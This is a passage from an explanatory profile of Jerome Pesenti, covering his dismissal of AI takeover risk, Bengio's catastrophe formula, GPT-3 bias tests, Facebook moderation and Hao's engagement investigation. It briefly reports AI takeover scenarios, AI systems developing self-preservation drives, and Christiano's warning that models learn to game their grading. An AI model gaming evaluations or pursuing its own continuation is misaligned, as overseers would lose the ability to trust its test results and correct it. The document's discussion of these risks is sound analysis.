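Pesenti has never argued that a takeover is impossible. In 2020 he described "computers taking over the world" as something people projected 30 years ahead, and said nobody needed to imagine it to start working on AI's problems. He wanted AI systems that were less biased and worked for people of every skin color and origin, that were robust enough that a self-driving car would not suddenly run off the road, and that were transparent and left people enough control. He said this work would also protect us against "potential side effects in the far future", so he accepted that there might be something to protect against. He does not appear to have used the words "existential risk" in public. He talked instead about machines, computers or AI "taking over", which is one way an existential catastrophe might happen.

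Bengio's way of estimating the danger shows how much of this depends on Pesenti's timeline. In Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the chance of a catastrophe is roughly

*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D))

where A means that AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, B and C are two ways in which it could come to have harmful goals, and D means that existing defences protect us. One way to get harmful goals is for the AI to develop a strong drive to preserve itself or subgoals of its own. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens.

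If B and C each have a 10% chance and D has a 90% chance, for example, the risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 5,000 when A has a 1% chance and about 1 in 100 when A has a 50% chance. Someone who was sure that powerful AI was decades away could reasonably ignore this calculation for now, as Pesenti more or less did, but someone who takes Hassabis's forecast seriously can't.

The formula also has no separate term for self-improvement, which could make A more likely or bring it sooner but isn't necessary. A system that was very good at breaking into computers or persuading people might do enormous damage even if it couldn't match people at other tasks, such as plumbing. A takeover could therefore be a serious danger even if Pesenti is right about both the word AGI and the singularity.

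In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that people should take precautions against an extreme outcome when nobody can rule it out. Critics can fairly reply that this doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on a danger they think very unlikely.

Pesenti's strongest complaint was that people looked to a distant future and forgot the real problems of today. He told Turck that this "bugs me in this whole debate". He gave no example of talk about takeover drawing money or researchers away from work on bias, though public debate does have room for only so many topics. When TIME asked Bengio about the tension between the two camps, he said he had campaigned on AI and human rights for much longer than he had talked about existential risk. He did not see the causes as opposed and compared them to adapting to climate change and trying to limit it. He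 said both causes need governments to have a say in how companies use AI.

Pesenti's argument also undermines itself here. If making AI robust and transparent protects people in the far future too, anyone who fears a takeover has a reason to support that work.

But it may not protect them enough. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that games its grading might also do well on tests of fairness and robustness, so passing them would prove less than Pesenti assumed. Christiano's three years end in November 2029, before Pesenti's decade is up. This is one expert's judgement, and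 others in the field think the danger is much smaller.

### What has he said since leaving Meta?

Pesenti held the same view eighteen months after he left. "I'm not worried about doomer risks, like from the AI taking over", he said in a podcast interview, IoT For All's *How AI is Transforming Education* (2023). He worried instead about systems already in use, for example that language models would fill the web with worthless text. ChatGPT had been out for a year by then, and he admitted that AI tools were reaching schools "much faster than people assume", but this didn't change his opinion about takeover.

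In that interview he came closer to Christiano's concern than he perhaps realised. He said people should pay more attention to the objectives they give AI, because every system learns to optimise something. TikTok's system optimises engagement, whether or not anyone learns anything from it. Pesenti saw this as a reason to build a learning app with a better objective, whereas Christiano fears what happens when a far more capable system pursues the wrong objective.

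Since then Pesenti has talked mostly about education. In January 2024 he was optimistic about AI making people more productive, and he discussed responsibility and regulation, according to the podcast notes for *Jerome Pesenti of Sizzle AI* (Murray, 2024). He talked at length about tutoring with Fore and Suarez, and later with Sarlin, but did not discuss AGI. In October 2025 Campus, an online two-year college backed by Altman, bought Sizzle and made him its chief technology officer (Campus, 2025). He has made no known public statement changing his mind about AGI or takeover, or responding to the events of 2026.

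## How did Pesenti deal with the present harms he said mattered more?

Pesenti treated bias and harmful content as hard engineering problems, and his group built very large systems to tackle them. He said much less about the ranking systems that determine what people see on Facebook and keep them scrolling. His group also worked on those systems, and he appears to have questioned their effects publicly only after he left the company.

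### What did his GPT-3 test show?

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting selected developers use GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. One early product was Thoughts, an app that turned a single word into a tweet. On 18 July Pesenti tweeted what the app had written when given the words "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust". In his tweet, which AIhub reproduces, he called GPT-3 "surprising and creative" but "unsafe due to harmful biases". He wanted more progress on responsible AI before anyone put language-generating models into production.

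This was a demonstration rather than a measurement. In his tweet, Pesenti didn't say how many outputs he had looked at before choosing these, and he gave no results for comparable words such as "Christians" or "men". The app's own instructions to GPT-3 may also have encouraged provocative tweets. His tweet is the only report listed under *Incident 222* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms from AI.

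GPT-3's admirers chose their examples too. The Columbia University philosopher Raphaël Millière posted an impressive essay by the model and admitted he had picked the best of several outputs. Pesenti's test also fails the standard Millière gave for a serious assessment, which was many trials of each task and no cherry-picking, according to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020).

But more careful tests supported him. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its GPT-3 paper that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". The model described women by their appearance more often than it did men, and the words it used around Black people were consistently among the most negative for any race, according to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias*. Larger versions seemed somewhat less biased than smaller ones. Researchers at Stanford and McMaster universities later compared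 religions, which Pesenti's test had not done. They gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions contained violence. Other religions produced much lower rates, The Next Web (2021) reported.

Facebook's models had similar problems. Researchers who tested GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for toxic text told Fortune (2020) that their paper's findings applied to nearly every popular language model, including Facebook's RoBERTa. In the same week as the GPT-3 launch coverage, VentureBeat (2020) noted reports that Instagram's moderation algorithm was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. Facebook, which owns Instagram, said it was creating teams to study how its algorithms affected different groups.

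### Is it safer to publish a model or to control access to it?

Altman replied that OpenAI shared Pesenti's concern about bias. He wrote that it was "a big part of why we're starting off with a beta" and that OpenAI would review apps for safety before they went live. He added that OpenAI did not yet have a service in production for billions of users. OpenAI had also turned on a toxicity filter by default, but a spokesperson would not tell VentureBeat what it could do.

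When it launched the API, OpenAI had also argued that it could cut off a customer who misused GPT-3, whereas nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. This is a good argument for controlled access, but Thoughts was a poor example of such control. The app was public during the beta, so OpenAI had either not yet reviewed it or had approved it.

Facebook had done the opposite with its chatbot BlenderBot that spring, letting anyone download the model. BlenderBot was trained partly on conversations from Reddit. Five weeks before the GPT-3 tweet, Pesenti told Turck that "you cannot really control" what such bots will say. He said BlenderBot wasn't ready for products and advised against training a production bot on Reddit.

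Pesenti was consistent in one respect, since he objected to putting a biased model into products and had offered BlenderBot for research. He also thought openness made AI more honest, because outsiders could check a company's claims. But warning that a model is unfit for products does not stop anyone from building products with it. Pesenti had no way to enforce his position, while Altman could enforce his rules, at least in principle.

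Facebook's practice later moved a little towards OpenAI's. In May 2022, a month before Pesenti left, Meta released OPT-175B, a model about the same size as GPT-3. In a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press, Meta argued that far more researchers needed access to such models "in order to conduct reproducible research". It published the smaller versions freely but made researchers apply for the largest, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

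### How did Facebook look for harmful posts?

Content moderation was the present harm Pesenti knew best. He told Turck that Facebook had 30,000 human moderators and billions of pieces of content a day. Even one billion would be more than 33,000 a day for each moderator, so software had to find most of the harmful content and remove much of it.

One of the main tools was XLM-R, a language model trained on about 100 languages at once. Engineers trained it first on ordinary text, to learn in general how words relate across languages, and then on specific tasks such as recognising hate speech or bullying. Training examples in one language could help the model in another that had few. This mattered a great deal in countries such as Myanmar, where Facebook had found little Burmese material to train on.

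XLM-R is a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and the toxicity researchers had said their findings applied to RoBERTa, among other models. This gave Facebook a good reason to check whether XLM-R made biased moderation decisions, though it doesn't prove that it did.

The text of a post is often not enough to show whether it is harmful, because a harmless sentence and a harmless picture can make a vicious joke together. Pesenti's team therefore built systems that fed text, images and video into a single network, along with information about who had posted them and how other people had reacted. Facebook relied on outside fact-checkers to identify false claims. Once they had flagged a post, software converted it into a list of numbers that represented its content and searched for posts with similar numbers, so it could catch copies that someone had cropped or reworded.

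Facebook also ran two public competitions. In the first, entrants built software to detect deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered or invented. Pesenti expected progress but also "an arms race" that would never end. Facebook announced the results two days after Turck published the interview. The best entries were right about 83% of the time on the public test videos, but the winner was right only about 65% of the time on a hidden set. In the second competition, entrants built software to detect hateful memes. The winning system was about 73% accurate, compared with about 85% for people.

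Facebook had plenty of videos and memes, but its users had not agreed to their use in research, so the company made much of the material for these competitions from scratch. Pesenti said this took an enormous amount of work.

Facebook most liked to quote a figure much higher than either competition's. AI flagged about 95% of the hate speech that Facebook removed between July and September 2020, according to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That figure only compares AI with users' reports, and doesn't measure how much of all the hate speech AI found. If people posted 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 100 of them, 95 of which AI found first, the company could truthfully report 95% even though 900 messages were still up.

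The gap was at least about as large as that example suggests. In October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported internal estimates that Facebook's systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Facebook replied that the best measure was how often people saw hate speech. It put that at about five views in every 10,000 and said the rate had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Both sets of figures could be right. Facebook could show hateful posts to fewer people without removing them, and five views in 10,000 is still a very large number on a network of that size.

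### What did he think caused bias?

Pesenti told Turck that intelligence is biased by nature, because it involves drawing quick conclusions from incomplete information. He said engineers therefore had to decide which biases were unacceptable, monitor systems for them and train the systems to reduce them. For example, they could change a model's objective, the quantity it learns to maximise, so that the model lost points for gender bias.

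Ten days after that interview came out, his colleague LeCun started a much angrier argument about the causes of bias. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE, which turns pixelated pictures of faces into sharp ones, and it had turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face. LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on Senegalese faces. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that the harms of machine learning came from more than bias in the data.

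LeCun was probably right that the data explained much of what PULSE did. The Duke team cited research that found about 73% of the faces produced by the image generator PULSE relied on were white, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020). Gebru was making the broader point that better data doesn't settle what a company should build, whom it should test it on or whether it should sell it. Her research with Joy Buolamwini of MIT had found that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

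LeCun made things worse by advising Gebru not to get emotional, which many women in the field thought sexist. On 25 June he said he admired her work and was sorry about how he had communicated. The same day Pesenti apologised for how the conversation had escalated and said it was important to listen to people who had experienced racial injustice. He promised that Facebook AI would change.

Johnson, writing for VentureBeat, pointed out that the apology lacked specifics and left out hiring. Facebook published some figures on the diversity of its staff but did not measure it at FAIR, which had no Black employees according to one analysis in 2019. The criticism was fair, because Pesenti had told Turck that AI should work equally well for people of every skin colour, and he had some power to change the makeup of his own laboratory.

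### What did Karen Hao find?

The most serious challenge to Facebook's record came nine months later, when Hao (2021) argued in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, that the company's Responsible AI team was working on the wrong problem. The team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had earlier built the tools that spread machine learning throughout Facebook. In April 2018, three months after Pesenti arrived, Quiñonero Candela set up a team to study how the company's algorithms affected society.

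At first the team had five people and considered many ideas, including a way to hide extreme comments by default. Then Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of bias against conservatives. In September 2018 Zuckerberg met Quiñonero, and bias became the team's top priority. The team built Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy across different groups of people. But using it was largely optional, and engineers' pay still depended partly on engagement (clicks, comments and shares).

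Hao argued that engagement was the real source of the harm. Facebook tested each new model on a small group of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far. People engage more with outrageous posts, so models that maximise engagement tend to spread them. Moderation software then has to catch posts that the ranking software is promoting. According to an internal presentation from 2016, Facebook's own recommendations led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. In 2018, Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts got more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules.

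Hao also found that Facebook's policy staff used a definition of fairness that could defeat the purpose of moderation. If one political group posts 100 false stories and another posts 50, a detector that catches 80% of each flags 80 from the first group and 40 from the second. Under Responsible AI's guidance, this was fair because the detector caught the same share of each group's false stories. The policy staff wanted the detector to affect conservatives no more than liberals. In this example, Facebook could achieve that only by ignoring 40 of the false stories it had caught or by flagging true ones. A former researcher told Hao that the policy staff had blocked a detector of medical misinformation on these grounds.

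Facebook denied much of this. A spokesperson said the company had set up Responsible AI because it was "the right thing to do", and that work on misinformation belonged to many teams with the right expertise. Hao replied that she had found no team on the company's list with a mandate to change the ranking models to limit misinformation. A spokesperson for the policy staff said the cases in earlier press reports were individual instances that journalists had mischaracterised. *MIT Technology Review* corrected one line that had suggested the head of policy used Fairness Flow himself.

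LeCun called the article "full of factual errors" and blamed cable news and talk radio for polarisation in America, The Next Web (2021) reported. He noted that polarisation had fallen in other countries where people used Facebook just as much. That is a reasonable objection to blaming Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't answer the narrower charge that Facebook knew its systems promoted extremist groups and repeatedly chose not to change them. Facebook also circulated an internal memo on polarisation, which a former employee who had studied the subject there called "corporate gaslighting", according to BuzzFeed News reporting quoted in Daring Fireball's *Facebook’s Playbook for Responding to Polarization Accusations* (2021). Ohlheiser's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (2021) reported that a member of Congress cited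 Hao's article in questioning Zuckerberg two weeks after it came out.

Pesenti made no known public reply to Hao, and LeCun was speaking for himself. But Hao's investigation is directly relevant to Pesenti's claim to care about present harms. He had told Turck that his group helped decide what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. He listed AI's existing problems as bias, robustness, transparency and users' control. He did not mention that a system could be accurate, robust and fair while showing everyone things that made their lives worse.

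Many of Hao's sources were anonymous, and she gave little space to the moderation systems that Pesenti's group had built. Her account doesn't establish what he knew about the blocked projects or whether he objected. But it suggests that Zuckerberg and the policy staff made the most important decisions about harm, which limited what better AI could achieve.

### What happened to face recognition and the Responsible AI team?

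On 2 November 2021 Pesenti announced in a company post that Facebook would shut down the system that recognised people's faces in photos and delete the face data of more than a billion people. He wrote that the technology had good uses, such as telling blind people who was in a picture, but that public concern about it was growing and regulators had not yet set clear rules.

This was his most concrete action on a present harm, because it removed a working system and made the product worse for some users. Facebook also had strong legal reasons to do it. Earlier that year a judge had approved its $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, who had accused it of collecting their face data without consent. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had halted or ended sales of face recognition to police in 2020, partly because of Gebru and Buolamwini's research.

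The Responsible AI team lost its central place in the company's AI work in the June 2022 reorganisation, which Pesenti had helped design, as Axios reported. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, had told Hao that product teams would take on more of this work as it matured, but "the central team is still needed". In November 2023 Meta broke up the team and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. The company said they would continue to work on safety there.

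Pesenti had left seventeen months earlier and bears no direct responsibility for the break-up. There was also a case for putting such people closer to the products, since a central team whose tools are optional can easily end up with no influence. But people inside a product team find it harder to recommend against a release, because their managers' success depends on the product.

### Did he later concede Hao's point?

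Pesenti partly acknowledged these harms. In February 2024 he told Silicon Republic that he had worked at Meta to make its products safer and more valuable, but wondered whether AI was having a positive effect (*Former Meta VP says AI has ‘thrown a wrench’ in education*). He asked whether a system built to keep people "doom scrolling" was making their lives better. He later made the remark to Sarlin about keeping people "hooked".

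This is close to Hao's central claim that Facebook's systems optimized for engagement whether or not it was good for people. Pesenti also included his own team in the criticism, which few executives do. But he was talking about wasted time, while Hao was writing about lies, extremism and, in Myanmar, genocide. Pesenti has not publicly accepted that the ranking systems contributed to those harms, or that Facebook's leaders blocked attempts to fix the systems.

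At Sizzle he planned to use some of the same techniques, adding streaks and leaderboards like those in the language app Duolingo to reward people for coming back every day. Learning may well be better for them than watching videos, but an app can keep students coming back without teaching them much, so Sizzle would have to measure learning as carefully as Facebook measured clicks.
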